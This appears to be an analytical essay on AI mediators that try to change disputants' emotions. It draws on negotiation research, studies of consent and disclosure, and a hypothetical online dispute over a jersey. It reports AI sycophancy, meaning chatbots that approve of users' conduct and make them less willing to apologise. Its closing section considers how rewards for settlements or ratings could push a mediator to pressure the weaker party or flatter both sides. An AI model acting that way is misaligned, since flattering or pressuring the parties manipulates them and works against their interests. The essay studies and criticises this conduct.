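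A change of emotion can affect whether the parties reach a deal, what it is worth to each of them, or whether each still endorses it later, without affecting the other two. In *The Three Faces of Eve* (2006), Kopelman, Rosette and Thompson coached people to display positive, negative or neutral emotions in a simulated dispute between a property developer and a carpentry contractor. The emotion they displayed made no difference to how often they settled, but people who displayed positive emotion were more likely to write a future business relationship into the contract.

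### Good moods, anger and joint gains

Much of the hope that calmer parties will find more joint gains goes back to *The influence of positive affect and visual access* (Carnevale and Isen, 1986). Carnevale and Isen put some pairs of people in a good mood with cartoons and a small gift, then had them bargain over the sale of appliances. *An Influence of Positive Affect on Decision Making in Complex Situations* (Isen, 2001) reports that when pairs met face to face without the good mood, the talks often became hostile and the most common result was no agreement. Face-to-face pairs in a good mood were most likely to reach the best deal available to both. They also had a better idea of what each item was worth to the other side, without being told.

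The good mood improved both the settlement rate and the value of the deals. It was an incidental emotion, of the kind a mediator might produce with coffee and cookies. But *From the Field to the Laboratory*, a review of Carnevale's career by Putnam, Olekalns and colleagues, reports that it helped only the pairs who met face to face. That is discouraging for an AI mediator that works by text. One possible reason is that a good mood helps by preventing hostility, and the pairs who couldn't see each other had less hostility to prevent. If so, a good mood might still help in a text chat between two people who have called each other frauds, where there is plenty of hostility. The experiment can't settle this, because its participants were buying and selling appliances and had no grievance against each other.

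Cheering people up is also different from calming them down. Carnevale and Isen put negotiators in a good mood, whereas the clearest effect of Hale and Gratch's AI mediator was to reduce negative emotion. For evidence about anger, Hale and Gratch cite *The Influence of Anger and Compassion on Negotiation Performance* (Allred, Mallozzi and colleagues, 1997), which found that negotiators who felt a lot of anger and little compassion for each other achieved fewer joint gains and were less keen to work together again. They didn't win a larger share for themselves either. However, the Program on Negotiation's *Conflict Management* describes the study as comparing people who reported different feelings. If so, some of them may have become angry because the bargaining was going badly.

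The same article describes an experiment by Nicholas Anderson and Margaret Neale that complicates the case for calming people. They angered one negotiator in some pairs. Some of the angry negotiators were sure that the other person had provoked them on purpose, and others weren't. Pairs with an angry but unsure negotiator created more value than pairs in a neutral or slightly positive mood, which did better than pairs with a negotiator who was angry and sure. Neale's explanation is that people who are certain whom to blame stop taking in information, while people who are uncertain keep looking for it.

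If this holds in disputes, a mediator may not need to reduce the buyer's anger. It could be enough to point out that the seller may have worded the listing badly by accident. A soothing tone would leave the buyer just as sure that the seller is a cheat, but this explanation might make the buyer less sure and more willing to ask what the seller wants, even if still angry about the jersey.

One party's mood may also matter more than the other's. *Affect from Top Down* reports two studies in which the more powerful negotiator's general cheerfulness was the best predictor of trust and joint gains. Cheerfulness had no relation to how the two sides divided the value, so cheerful negotiators didn't seem to get a smaller share. But the studies measured lasting traits, which a mediator can't change during a conversation about a refund.

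### When anger wins concessions

Calming an angry party can cost that party money, because anger can win concessions. In experiments that Van Kleef and colleagues published in 2004, people bargained by computer and received messages the researchers had written in advance. They conceded more when the messages sounded angry. Olekalns and Druckman (2014), in *With Feeling*, explain that people take anger as a sign that the other side can't go much further, and begin to fear there will be no deal. A customer who tells a car dealer "that price is a joke," for example, seems to reveal something about the most they will pay.

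Anger helps a negotiator only under certain conditions. Olekalns and Druckman report that it wins more when it is about the offer than when it is about the other person, and when the other person thinks it is justified. It works for powerful negotiators, but a weaker party's anger tends to provoke anger in return. In conflicts about values, anger leads to retaliation.

The jersey dispute fails most of these conditions. "You are a fraud" is about the seller, who thinks it is unjustified, and the quarrel is partly about honesty. The anger also reveals little about the buyer's limits, since the seller already knows that the buyer wants $75. Paying in response to an accusation may also look like admitting it. These differences would explain why Friedman and colleagues found in 2004 that anger made online disputes harder to settle, while Van Kleef and colleagues found in the same year that it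 won concessions. Hale and Gratch cite a later study by Brett and colleagues, which similarly found that parties to online disputes were less likely to settle when one used negative emotion to attack the other's dignity.

A mediator therefore needs to know what effect the anger is having before trying to reduce it. In the jersey dispute, the buyer probably has little to lose by calming down. In a mediated wage negotiation, the employer may raise a low offer because the union is angry about it. If the mediator calms the union's negotiators, the parties may settle sooner but at a lower wage. That would improve the settlement rate while leaving the union with a worse deal.

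Replacing anger with a different emotion can also affect how much money changes hands. Olekalns and Druckman report that disappointment makes the other side feel guilty and offer more, unless they regard the disappointed person as an outsider. Putnam and colleagues describe experiments by Dehghani and colleagues in which people bargained over objects, some of which they were unwilling to trade for anything. When such objects were at stake, a sad opponent won more concessions than an angry one. So a mediator who helps the buyer replace "you are a thief" with "I was so disappointed for my nephew" may also help the buyer get a larger refund. A mediator who wants to treat the parties equally would have to offer the seller the same help.

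Emotions can also reveal what a party cares about, though not always in a useful way. In a study by Pietroni and colleagues that Olekalns and Druckman summarise, negotiators looked harder for trades when the other side showed happiness about its most important issues and anger about its least important ones. They looked less hard when these emotions were reversed. Most people in a dispute show the reversed pattern, because they are angriest about what matters most to them. A mediator could pass on the information without the anger, for example by telling a seller that the buyer cares far more about a refund than an apology.

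### Reappraisal over several months

The best evidence that a changed emotion can have lasting effects comes from political conflict. Halperin, Porat and colleagues (2013), in *Can Emotion Regulation Change Political Attitudes in Intractable Conflicts*, trained Israelis to reappraise events in the conflict with the Palestinians. The first study was a laboratory study of 39 Jewish Israelis, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Reappraisal Defuses Strong Emotional Responses to Israel-Palestine Conflict*. Some of them practised looking at upsetting photographs with a scientist's detached, analytical eye. Then everyone watched a four-minute presentation, with music, about rocket attacks from Gaza and the kidnapping of an Israeli soldier. Afterwards, the trained participants were more supportive of conciliatory policies and less supportive of aggressive ones than the others.

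The second study used a real event, the Palestinians' bid for recognition at the United Nations. Halperin described it in a talk at Oxford, *Can Emotion Regulation Change Political Attitudes in Intractable and Religious Conflict* (2012). Participants had one training session, and the researchers reminded them several times over the following week to reappraise. About ten days after the training, average support for compromise was 2.72 in the trained group and 2.28 in the control group. Five months later, support for conciliatory policies was 3.20 in the trained group and 2.79 in the control group, while anger towards Palestinians was 3.34 in the trained group and 4.04 in the control group. All these differences were statistically significant, although only about 50 people took part in the final round. The difference in negative emotion between the groups statistically accounted for much of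 the difference in their political views.

*Emotion Regulation and Attitudes Toward Conflict in Colombia* (Hurtado-Parrado, Sierra-Puentes and colleagues, 2019) repeated the laboratory study with 108 Colombian students in the week before the 2016 referendum on peace with the FARC guerrillas. The training again reduced negative emotion. On a six-point scale, support for passages from the peace accord averaged 4.88 among the trained students and 4.56 among the others. This difference was statistically significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.043), which the researchers used because they had predicted its direction. The training had no detectable effect on support for hostile statements by the accord's opponents, and the researchers didn't follow up with the students.

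These studies give some evidence on whether a new view of a conflict can last, but their conditions were very different from mediation. No participant negotiated with anyone, and only one side of each conflict received the training. Hurtado-Parrado and colleagues also excluded 31 volunteers who had witnessed violence or had similar experiences, on the advice of their ethics committee. This protected the volunteers, but the remaining participants were less directly affected by the conflict than the parties in a mediation are.

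Reappraisal may also be hardest for the people who most need it. It takes time and effort, and *Managing emotions in the age of political polarization* warns that it can fail when people are very agitated. The Israeli participants learned the technique before the upsetting event and practised it for a week. A furious seller who first encounters it during a quarrel may not manage it. An AI mediator could teach both parties the technique in private sessions before the talks. This would suit supporters of open influence, because the parties would know what they were learning and could decide when to use it.

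### The costs of a good mood

People in a good mood may be easier to deceive. In *On being happy and gullible*, Forgas and East (2008) used short films to put people in a good, neutral or bad mood, then showed them interviews with people who denied committing a theft. Some of the denials were lies. Happy viewers were more inclined to believe the denials, while those in a bad mood were more sceptical and better at spotting the lies.

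Isen argues the opposite, that a good mood makes people think more carefully if the task interests them or matters to them. In one experiment, medical students had to decide which of six imaginary patients was most likely to have lung cancer. Students whom the researchers had put in a good mood were less confused by the information and combined it better, and many went on to diagnose the other patients without being asked. Isen also cites experiments in which happy people avoided real risks more than others did, perhaps because they wanted to protect their good mood.

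Both findings may be right. The medical students had to put together reliable information, while Forgas and East's viewers had to decide whether to believe someone. A party to a dispute has to do both. In a good mood, the buyer might see more quickly that the seller would trade a refund for a better review, but might also believe a seller who falsely says that the page never mentioned Bryant. A mediator who doesn't know which party is honest can't tell whether the added trust is helping the parties exchange information or helping one deceive the other.

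A decision can also outlast the emotion behind it. In *The enduring impact of transient emotions on decision making*, Andrade and Ariely (2009) used one film clip to make some people angry and another to make others happy. Each person then received an unfair offer for dividing a sum of money. If they rejected it, neither side got anything. The angry people rejected it more often, although the film had nothing to do with the offer. When they faced similar decisions after the feeling had faded, they still behaved differently from the people who had been happy. Andrade and Ariely think that people remember what they chose and take it as a guide to what they want, but don't remember the mood they were in.

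This supports the case for calming a seller who is about to walk out in a rage, because the seller may treat the next complaint the same way. But it is also a reason for caution, because a seller who accepts poor terms while an AI mediator is soothing them may accept similar terms from the next customer, even after the calm has worn off. And if people tend to stand by what they have already done, a party's support for an agreement a month later doesn't necessarily show that the agreement was good.

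### Validation before a roommate dispute

Validation is one of the gentlest ways to change a party's feelings, and language models do it often. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, Bergen and Kraus (2026) studied its effects in private sessions before a negotiation. Human mediators often skip these sessions. Bergen and Kraus cite a survey of more than 1,000 mediators in which 34% held no substantive discussions before the first session in civil cases, and 61% held none in family cases.

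The participants were students who imagined sharing a home with two other people and disagreeing with them about chores, quiet hours and guests. Each talked for eight to ten minutes with either a professional mediator or an AI system based on GPT-4o. One part of the system wrote the messages, another estimated what the student cared about, and a third, the critic, could reject a message before the student saw it. When one student said they didn't want to dust or vacuum, the system called this "reasonable as a preference" and suggested offering to do some other chore.

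In several ways the system did as well as the professionals. Students in both groups came to trust their mediator more and grew more confident that the talks would turn out well for everyone. The system estimated the students' priorities better than the professionals did. But it affirmed students' statements about twice as often as the human mediators did, and some students complained that it was "too positive". Bergen and Kraus then revised its instructions and tested it on 22 more students.

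| | First AI version | Professional mediators | Revised AI version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 20 | 18 | 22 |
| Messages that affirmed the student | 36.6% | 18.9% | 16.8% |
| Change in how important the issues seemed (five-point scale) | +0.20 | −0.36 | Not reported |
| Trust in the mediator | Rose from 2.80 to 3.47 | Rose from 3.09 to 3.73 | 3.00 to 3.41, not significant |
| Messages the critic rejected | 2.6% | No critic | 22.2% |

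After talking to the first AI version, students rated the three issues as slightly more important than before, while those who talked to a professional rated them as less important. Bergen and Kraus interpret this to mean that positions hardened in the first group and softened in the second. The difference fits the suspicion that people who hear that their wishes are reasonable see less need to give any of them up.

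The AI and the professionals differed in much more than how often they affirmed people, so other explanations are possible. Bergen and Kraus give no significance test for the difference, and the groups were small. A higher rating isn't always a bad sign, because a student who realises that quiet hours matter enormously, and guests hardly at all, is in a better position to trade one for the other. An average across the three issues doesn't show whether a student has realised this or become stubborn about everything.

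The revised instructions told the system to affirm people only when this would help in the negotiation, to challenge vague answers, and to ask questions such as "What if your roommate sees this completely differently?" It also had to find out whether the student had a backup plan. The critic became stricter too. As a result, the system affirmed people slightly less often than the professionals had. But Bergen and Kraus don't report whether the second group's positions still hardened, so they have shown that they can change how the system talks, but not that this makes people more flexible. Trust no longer rose significantly, and they suggest that people who are used to flattering chatbots may find a more demanding one jarring.

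The critic failed in the first version because it approved nearly every message, since almost none was objectionable by itself. A party may think nothing of hearing "that's reasonable" once, but after hearing it every minute or so, they may conclude that they have nothing to reconsider. Bergen and Kraus therefore recommend checking whole conversations as well as single messages.

None of the students went on to negotiate. The experiment shows how they felt when they were about to begin, but not whether they would have reached a deal, what it would have been worth, or whether they would have stuck to it.

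### Flattery and the willingness to apologise

Larger experiments have tested what happens when an AI system takes one person's side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 language models approved of what users had done, and found that the models did so 49% more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. Other users had judged every one of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side 51% of the time. The models included GPT-4o, and newer ones may behave differently.

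Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of these quarrels and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. Those who received approval were more convinced that they were right, and less willing to apologise, try to improve the situation or change their behaviour. This willingness was 28% and 21% lower in the imagined quarrels and 10% lower in the real ones. Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict, and 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

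The effect depended on whether the reply approved of the person's conduct, not on whether its tone was warm or neutral. This suggests that a mediator's warmth alone does no harm. It also fits the usual advice to acknowledge feelings without agreeing. For example, "anyone would be upset to read that" should be safer than "you were right to answer that review".

However, a seller who reads "I can see why you responded that way" may think the mediator agrees with them. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. Without that condition, nobody can tell how much of the gap came from approval making people stubborn and how much from disapproval making them sorry.

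A mediator's approval may affect the parties especially strongly because a mediator's role depends on seeming objective. In the experiment that varied whether the reply supposedly came from a person or an AI, approval had a stronger effect on participants who considered the adviser objective. If an AI mediator privately assures both the buyer and the seller that they acted reasonably, each may return to the talks calmer but more certain of being right, and so less likely to agree to a deal.

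The parties are unlikely to notice the problem. Participants rated the approving replies as better, had more trust in the chatbots that gave them, and were 13% more willing to use those chatbots again. The approving replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. An AI mediator could easily correct this omission because it has heard from the other person.

Being unwilling to apologise is a bad result only if the person has something to apologise for. In the imagined quarrels, outsiders had already decided that the person did. A jersey seller whose listing was accurate has less reason to apologise. If an experiment counted every apology as progress, a mediator would score well even for getting one from the wrong person.

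### What a decisive study would measure

Hale and Gratch recorded whether the parties settled and how many points each earned, but asked nobody about the agreement later. A follow-up study could give the parties a week in which either could cancel the deal without penalty. What they did after cooling down would be more informative than whether they said they were satisfied. After a few months, the researchers could check whether the parties had kept to the terms and would sign again.

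The study would also have to count the people who left without a deal. For example, if nobody works on the parties' emotions in 100 disputes, 50 might end in a deal, and both parties might still endorse 45 of those deals later, a rate of 90%. If a mediator calms the parties in another 100 disputes, 60 might end in a deal, and both parties might still endorse 48 of them, a rate of 80%. Judged by this rate, calming the parties would make their agreements worse. But it would also produce three more deals that both parties endorse, and seven more that at least one party regrets. Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad it is to regret a deal compared with having none, so the researchers should also ask the people who left without a deal whether they wish they had settled.

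Such a study would have to be much larger than existing ones. It would need about 290 settled disputes in each group to have a good chance of detecting a drop in endorsement from 80% to 70%. It should also include two human parties and vary the mediator's attempts to change the parties' emotions separately from its suggestions about terms.

The jersey dispute scenario has no true version of the listing, so researchers would need to write one, keep it from everyone during the talks, and show it to the parties before asking whether they still endorse the deal. A party who compromised and then learned they had been right would naturally feel some regret. But if the calmed parties regretted their deals much more often than the others did, the mediator had probably persuaded them to give up claims they would otherwise have kept.

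## Consent and disclosure

A party who has agreed to emotional influence has less reason to complain about it. *Coercion and Self-Determination in Court-Connected Mediation* (Hedeen, 2005) mentions parties who have settled nearly everything and ask the mediator to push them to close the last gap. The mediator acts angry and disappointed, each side gives a little more, and both can blame the mediator for the concessions. The mediator is pretending, but the parties asked for pressure and can guess that some of it is an act. Hedeen leaves open whether this still compromises their self-determination.

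Consent has limits, though. The seller can let the mediator suggest kinder explanations to the seller, but can't consent for the buyer. Some faults remain even if everyone agrees. Under the Association of Family and Conciliation Courts' *Model Standards for Family and Divorce Mediation* (2025), a mediator who can no longer be impartial must withdraw, whatever the parties say. A consent form therefore couldn't fix an AI mediator's bias towards shops. Mamo (2024) argues more generally in *Unsettling the Self* that self-determination requires more than a voluntary, informed decision about settlement.

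### Four conditions

Consent usually has to be informed, specific, voluntary and revocable, which means the person must understand what they are agreeing to, agree to that particular thing, have a real choice, and be able to change their mind. Mediation makes each of these conditions difficult to meet.

*Court Ordered Mediation and Informed Consent* (Pollack, 2021) equates the "informed" choices that the general Model Standards require with informed consent. A seller who has just read "LIAR AND A CROOK" may be too angry to give it. Most angry people can still understand a sentence such as "I may suggest another explanation for what the buyer did." They are worse at judging whether they will want such suggestions, and may refuse everything or click "yes" just to get to the argument. The mediator could ask earlier, perhaps when the seller opens an account on the site, but a calm seller with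 no dispute in mind will hardly read the question.

Asking afterwards has the opposite problem, because the mediator may have produced the mood in which the seller answers. Someone who has just been soothed for half an hour will probably approve of it, so their answer the next morning would be more reliable.

Consent can also be too vague. Suppose both parties agree to "help with communication", and the mediator then times the story about the nephew to make the seller feel guilty. This is communication and may even help, but the seller probably expected the mediator only to soften rude wording. A more specific request would be "I may tell you things about the buyer's situation that could make you more sympathetic." Even a seller who agreed to that could object to the mediator timing the story to make them feel guilty.

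Finally, a party must be able to withdraw, either from the mediation or just from the soothing. Some human mediators resist this. Hedeen cites interviews in which Florida mediators said that they, not the parties, should declare an impasse. He also cites a Texas plaintiff who was taking heart medicine and claimed that, despite his chest pains, he had to stay until he was willing to agree.

Leaving a text chat is easier, but withdrawing consent can still be complicated. A seller might ask at the start, "Calm me down if I lose my temper," and an hour later type, "Stop calming me down." The mediator can remind the seller once of the earlier request, but it must then follow the later one for the consent to be revocable.

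### When a court orders the mediation

The usual defence of court-ordered mediation distinguishes coercion into mediation from coercion in mediation, a distinction Hedeen quotes from the law professor Frank Sander. On this view, a judge may order the buyer and seller to attend because each can still refuse every offer. Sally Merry, who studied such programmes, rejected the distinction. She argued that people bargain differently from the start if they expect someone to impose a result when the talks fail.

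Pressure gets people to attend mediation. In three early programmes that applied low to moderate pressure, 35% of cases reached a session, compared with 56% in five Florida programmes with "quite high" pressure and 90% in a prosecutor-sponsored Minnesota project. Some programmes sent letters on official stationery warning that anyone who failed to appear might face criminal charges. In New York, cases from courts were three times as likely to reach mediation as cases from social services and similar agencies, but less likely to end in agreement.

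Hedeen follows philosophers who hold that coercion depends on the harm a person believes they face, even if nobody could inflict it. A staff member in New York told Hedeen that staying away might have no consequences, but that there were "perceptions of consequences". If a court hosts an AI mediator and the seller suspects that the judge will find out who swore or who refused to calm down, ticking a box marked "I agree to emotional support" isn't a free choice, even if the judge never sees the chat.

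Agreeing to attend also doesn't authorise whatever the mediator does in the session. In one of Hedeen's examples, police officers had killed a man, and his parents took them to court. According to the parents' lawyer, the mediator repeatedly told them that they had no chance and that the case would destroy their family. They settled, but by the end of the day had decided that the deal was unacceptable. The mediator was inducing an emotion too, in this case fear. The federal court that reviewed the settlement wrote that "bullying" was not acceptable conduct for a mediator.

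Hedeen recommends a consent form that states how much pressure the mediator may apply, that the parties may leave at any time, and that the court won't hold a failure to settle against them. He also wants a cooling-off period before settlements become final, and a ban on mediators reporting anything of substance to the court. For an AI mediator, the form could also let a party attend, as the court ordered, but decline any attempt to change their feelings.

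### Asking once or every time

Agreeing once to a line such as "By continuing, you agree that the mediator may help you manage your emotions" isn't specific enough to justify much, because the line covers making a party feel guilty as well as suggesting a ten-minute break. Most operators would still find this the simplest way to ask, since it takes one click.

At the other extreme, the mediator could ask before every attempt, "Would you like to hear another way of looking at what the buyer did?" This gives the seller a real choice about each attempt. But Hale and Gratch's AI mediator stepped in about seven times per dispute, and people who face that many requests will probably stop reading them. Even before answering, the seller also learns from the question that another view exists, and may take it as a hint that they are being unreasonable.

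A better default for the jersey dispute is to have the parties consent to specific techniques. Before the talks, the mediator lists the few techniques it may use, and each party can refuse any of them. It then asks separately before using anything private, such as the story about the nephew.

Reilly (2023) would give the parties more influence than this. Mediators, courts and administrators usually decide how a mediation will run, although the Model Standards allow parties to help design it. Reilly therefore proposes that every court-connected mediation begin with a session in which the parties, their lawyers and the mediator negotiate the process. That makes sense for a custody case, but people in a dispute over a $75 jersey probably won't tolerate more negotiation about the process than choosing from a short menu.

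The parties may choose different techniques from the menu. If the seller accepts reappraisal and the buyer refuses it, the mediator would calm only the seller, which could cost the seller money if the buyer's anger wins concessions. The simplest fair rule is to use a technique only if both parties accept it. Under this rule, the buyer can deny the seller help the seller wants, but the seller can still ask for a break or get advice from someone else.

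### Facebook's week of altered feeds

Facebook's 2012 experiment with users' feeds is the best-known case of a company relying on general terms of service as consent to emotional influence. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes the method. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a list of positive or negative words. For one group of users, each positive post had between a 10% and a 90% chance of being left out each time they loaded their feed. For another group, the same was true of negative posts. Control groups lost a similar share of posts at random.

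The effects were tiny, at most 0.02 standard deviations. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own updates and 0.4 more negative words. People who saw fewer negative posts used 0.7 fewer negative words per thousand and 0.6 more positive ones. Kramer and his co-authors argued that even an effect of 0.001 standard deviations would have amounted to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook. Like Hale and Gratch, they measured what people wrote, which may differ from what people felt.

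The article stated that all users accept Facebook's Data Use Policy before opening an account, and that this constituted informed consent. *Emotional Contagion*, a section of the social research book *Bit by Bit*, describes an enormous outcry because participants had consented to nothing beyond the standard terms and no third party had meaningfully reviewed the ethics. Cornell University, where Guillory and Hancock worked, had decided that its review programme didn't apply because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes.

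The journal soon published an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* about the article. Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, accepted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the federal rules on human research. But she was concerned that Facebook's practices might not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and allowing people to opt out.

Accepting the terms of service fails at least three of the four conditions. The users didn't know about the experiment, so they couldn't withdraw from it, and they hadn't agreed to anything so specific. The small effect limits how much harm Facebook could have done, but the users still hadn't consented. An AI mediator has even more reason to ask for consent, because it tries to change how a particular person feels while that person is making a decision about money.

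### Does disclosure spoil the effect?

An AI mediator that discloses it is an AI may calm the parties less, if people find sympathy less comforting when they know it comes from a machine. *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) found that AI-written messages made people feel more heard than messages from humans, but that recipients felt less heard when they learned that an AI had written them. The two effects roughly cancelled out. According to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, people felt equally heard by the AI and by humans when both kinds of message were accurately labelled.

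*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin et al., 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people. To isolate the effect of believing that a human wrote a reply, the researchers used AI to write all the replies but attributed some to humans. People rated the replies as more empathic when they thought a human had written them, but less so if they suspected that the human had used AI. These effects came mainly from replies that emphasised shared feeling and care.

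Human mediators who draft their messages with AI may have an incentive not to disclose it. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated the same kind of advice as less empathic when it was labelled "human + AI" than when it was labelled "human". The difference was about a quarter of a standard deviation, as large as for advice labelled "AI". Mediators who disclose their use of AI may therefore seem no warmer than an AI mediator would.

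Later experiments suggest the opposite. In one from *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026), 600 people imagined arriving late for a job in a bookshop and listened to a rude supervisor. Everyone then heard the same recorded message of support, which half believed came from an AI system and half from a coworker. People in the AI group were less anxious (averaging 3.19 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.73 in the coworker group), had less negative feeling (2.80 compared with 3.06), and were less afraid that their supporter was judging them.

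A second simulation gave similar results even when the human supporter was a stranger from a hotline. Both simulations took place in 2021, before most people had used a modern chatbot. In 2023, Raveendhran and Foulk had 448 people discuss bad encounters from their own lives with a real human or a real AI system, and the AI again did better. But the humans and the AI wrote different things, so the label wasn't the only difference.

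The findings can be reconciled because Rubin and colleagues asked how empathic a reply was, while participants in these experiments reported how they felt afterwards. A seller might place little value on a machine's sympathy but be relieved that no person is judging them, and so find it easier to admit in private that the listing was unclear.

None of these supporters had a second party to deal with, as a mediator does. Hale and Gratch didn't reveal which participants were AI until after the talks, so their results don't show whether the mediator would have reduced anger in sellers who knew from the start. The labels in the other experiments disclosed only who wrote a message. Telling the seller "I am trying to make you less angry" discloses a purpose, and researchers would have to test the effect of that disclosure separately.

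Disclosure should also mention any human alternative, because many people would choose it. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of this research, reports that people still prefer human empathy, sometimes even when they rate the AI's more highly or have to wait for a human. An operator can't assume that sellers who accept an AI mediator would have chosen it over a person, because in a $75 dispute they may have had no other option.

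### If a technique works only in secret

An operator has no good reason to hide a technique from the party it is used on. If the technique works only while the party doesn't know about it, as with a false deadline, that counts against using it. A technique that still works after the party knows about it, such as a ten-minute break, doesn't need to be hidden.

The first half of this argument needs a qualification, because a message can also lose its effect when the reader is biased against its source. The mediator might tell the seller that the buyer may simply have misread the page. If the seller would consider this from a person but dismisses it from a machine, hiding that the mediator is a machine would help the seller take a good point seriously. Coben and Love's more honest remedy for this kind of bias would also work here. The mediator can ask the seller whether the explanation would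 sound more plausible coming from a person.

Sympathy is different, because it matters who offers it. "I know how you feel" means little if the sender doesn't. Rubin and colleagues found the largest penalty for replies about shared feeling, which suggests that readers draw the same distinction. They can reasonably discount such a message, so hiding its source withholds information they are entitled to consider.

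A mediator can be open about a technique without announcing it every time. A patient in a drug trial can agree in advance not to be told whether a pill is a placebo. Similarly, a buyer and seller can agree that the mediator may choose milder words without pointing out each one. The description they agree to has to be clear enough that they would recognise the technique if they read the chat later.

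Many techniques probably still work after disclosure, but somewhat less well. Reappraisal may lose little of its effect, since Halperin and colleagues taught it to people openly and still found less anger months later. Soothing phrases may lose more, so some sellers who would have stayed without the disclosure may walk out.

### Emotional data from private sessions

In a private session, an AI mediator can learn things about a party's feelings that the other side could exploit. The buyer might admit feeling ashamed of fighting over a jersey while the nephew is dying. A system that tracks emotion can also produce estimates of things the buyer never disclosed, such as whether the buyer concedes more when frightened. The buyer can decide what to type but can't easily control what the software infers from it, so confidentiality should cover these inferences as well as the buyer's words.

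People may confide more in a machine because they think it won't judge them. If the shop or the site's staff can read the chat, the mediator should tell the buyer before the chat begins. The parties can also leak information themselves. Kim warns in *What privacy leads must ask before allowing generative AI in settlement, mediation contexts* (December 2026) that companies in mediation may enter confidential settlement proposals into commercial AI tools. The tool's provider might keep the data, and the company might accidentally waive attorney-client privilege.

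The revised family standards cover some of this. The previous edition, from 2000, had no guidance on technology, while the new one defines technology to include AI and large language models. It says that before using technology, mediators should assess whether the parties can manage it, explain its benefits, challenges and alternatives, and obtain informed consent from everyone. They should also keep the data it processes as confidential as anything a party tells them in a traditional session.

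AFCC uses "should" for practices that a mediator may depart from only with very strong reason, and "shall" for those that leave no discretion. Mediators "shall" tell the parties that they may withdraw at any time and "shall" discuss confidentiality before any separate session, but only "should" get their consent to the use of AI. The provision on technology also assumes a human mediator and doesn't mention emotion. A mediator could follow it by getting consent to "an AI tool that suggests wording" without explaining that the wording is meant to calm someone.

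*Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (Cheng, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a small study of what users would want from a system that carries private views into a shared chat. The researchers built Spritz, which pauses a student team's chat when it detects tension, questions each member privately and posts an anonymous summary of their views. Twelve students in groups of three used it for 15 minutes while role-playing a disagreement over resources, then discussed it in a workshop.

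The students liked the AI's emotional role. One called it "a lubricant for team emotions", and another thought people would concede more willingly if it "first provides a bit of emotional value". They wanted a system that could switch between advising the team, translating between fields and challenging everyone's assumptions. But they doubted that it could stay neutral while giving advice, and pointed out that it couldn't take responsibility for that advice.

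Cheng, Chung and colleagues propose that people should be able to review, revise or withhold their private input before the system shares it. They would also let teams postpone or dismiss an intervention, and have the system make clear when it changes roles. Reviewing the wording matters even more in a dispute between two people, because each party will know that anything in an anonymous summary that they didn't say came from the other.

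The students had no real grievance and no money at stake, so the study can't show how an angry seller would react to the same softening. But it suggests that some people welcome emotional help when they can see who is giving it, which gives operators less reason to hide it.

### A specimen disclosure

Suppose the online marketplace hosting the shop provides the AI mediator. Before the talks, it could show the buyer and the seller the following message, with "yes" and "no" beside each numbered item. The marketplace would have to make every sentence in the message true, including those about who can read the chat and what happens to the data.

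> I am an AI system, and the marketplace pays for me. I can suggest terms, but I can't decide who is right or make you accept anything. I may also try to reduce the anger in this chat, because angry people sometimes miss deals they would want. I will use three methods, and only if you both say yes. I may suggest milder wording for your messages, though you can always send the original. I may suggest another explanation for what the other person did. With their permission, I may also tell you about their situation, which could make you more sympathetic to them. I won't invent facts or deadlines, and I won't claim to share your feelings. You can type "offers only" if you want me to stop trying to calm things down, and you can leave at any time. The marketplace won't penalize you for either choice. Before I pass on anything from our private chat, I will show you the exact wording and ask for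 your permission. An independent auditor may read the chat to check my conduct, but the other person and the marketplace's staff can't. I delete any estimates of your mood when the talks end. If you reach a deal, either of you can cancel it within 24 hours.

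## The operator's interests and the legal limits

A marketplace that pays for an AI mediator has its own reasons to want the jersey dispute to end. Staff time costs money, and an unhappy shop may move to another site. The operator (whoever runs the system) also decides what counts as a good result. It can train the mediator with rewards, or test several sets of instructions and keep the one that scores best. Human mediators may also want a high settlement rate, but they can't try thousands of phrasings to find which ones make people sign.

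### What different rewards favour

Suppose an operator tries three versions of a mediator on 100 jersey disputes each. The first presses the buyer to drop the refund if both sides withdraw their reviews. The second looks for a trade and proposes a partial refund, the withdrawal of both reviews and two apologies. The third privately tells each party that they are right, and it reaches the same deal as the second, but less often.

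The points below use the buyer's weights and the average seller's weights from Hale and Gratch's experiment, with zero for a walkout. The other numbers are invented.

| Version | Deals per 100 disputes | Minutes per dispute | Parties' rating (out of 5) | Buyer's average points | Seller's average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presses the buyer | 70 | 12 | 3.4 | 11 | 48 |
| Looks for a trade | 60 | 25 | 4.0 | 35 | 39 |
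| Tells each party they are right | 40 | 20 | 4.5 | 23 | 26 |

An operator who rewards settlements would choose the first version, which gets the most deals because buyers in this example give way more easily than sellers. If sellers gave way more easily, the operator would have the same reason to press them instead. A mediator that presses whoever is more likely to yield disadvantages people who are anxious, polite or new to mediation, though it may look neutral. It might warn a nervous buyer that going to court is slow and expensive, and never mention this to a stubborn seller.

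Rewarding speed also favours the first version, because pressing someone takes less time than finding out what they want. Speed has some value in a $75 dispute, since neither party wants to spend an afternoon on it. But an operator who rewards only speed gives the mediator a reason to skip the seller's complaint about the review.

Cheng and colleagues found that people prefer chatbots that take their side, so rewarding user approval would favour the third version. A party who walks out in anger may also never fill in the rating form.

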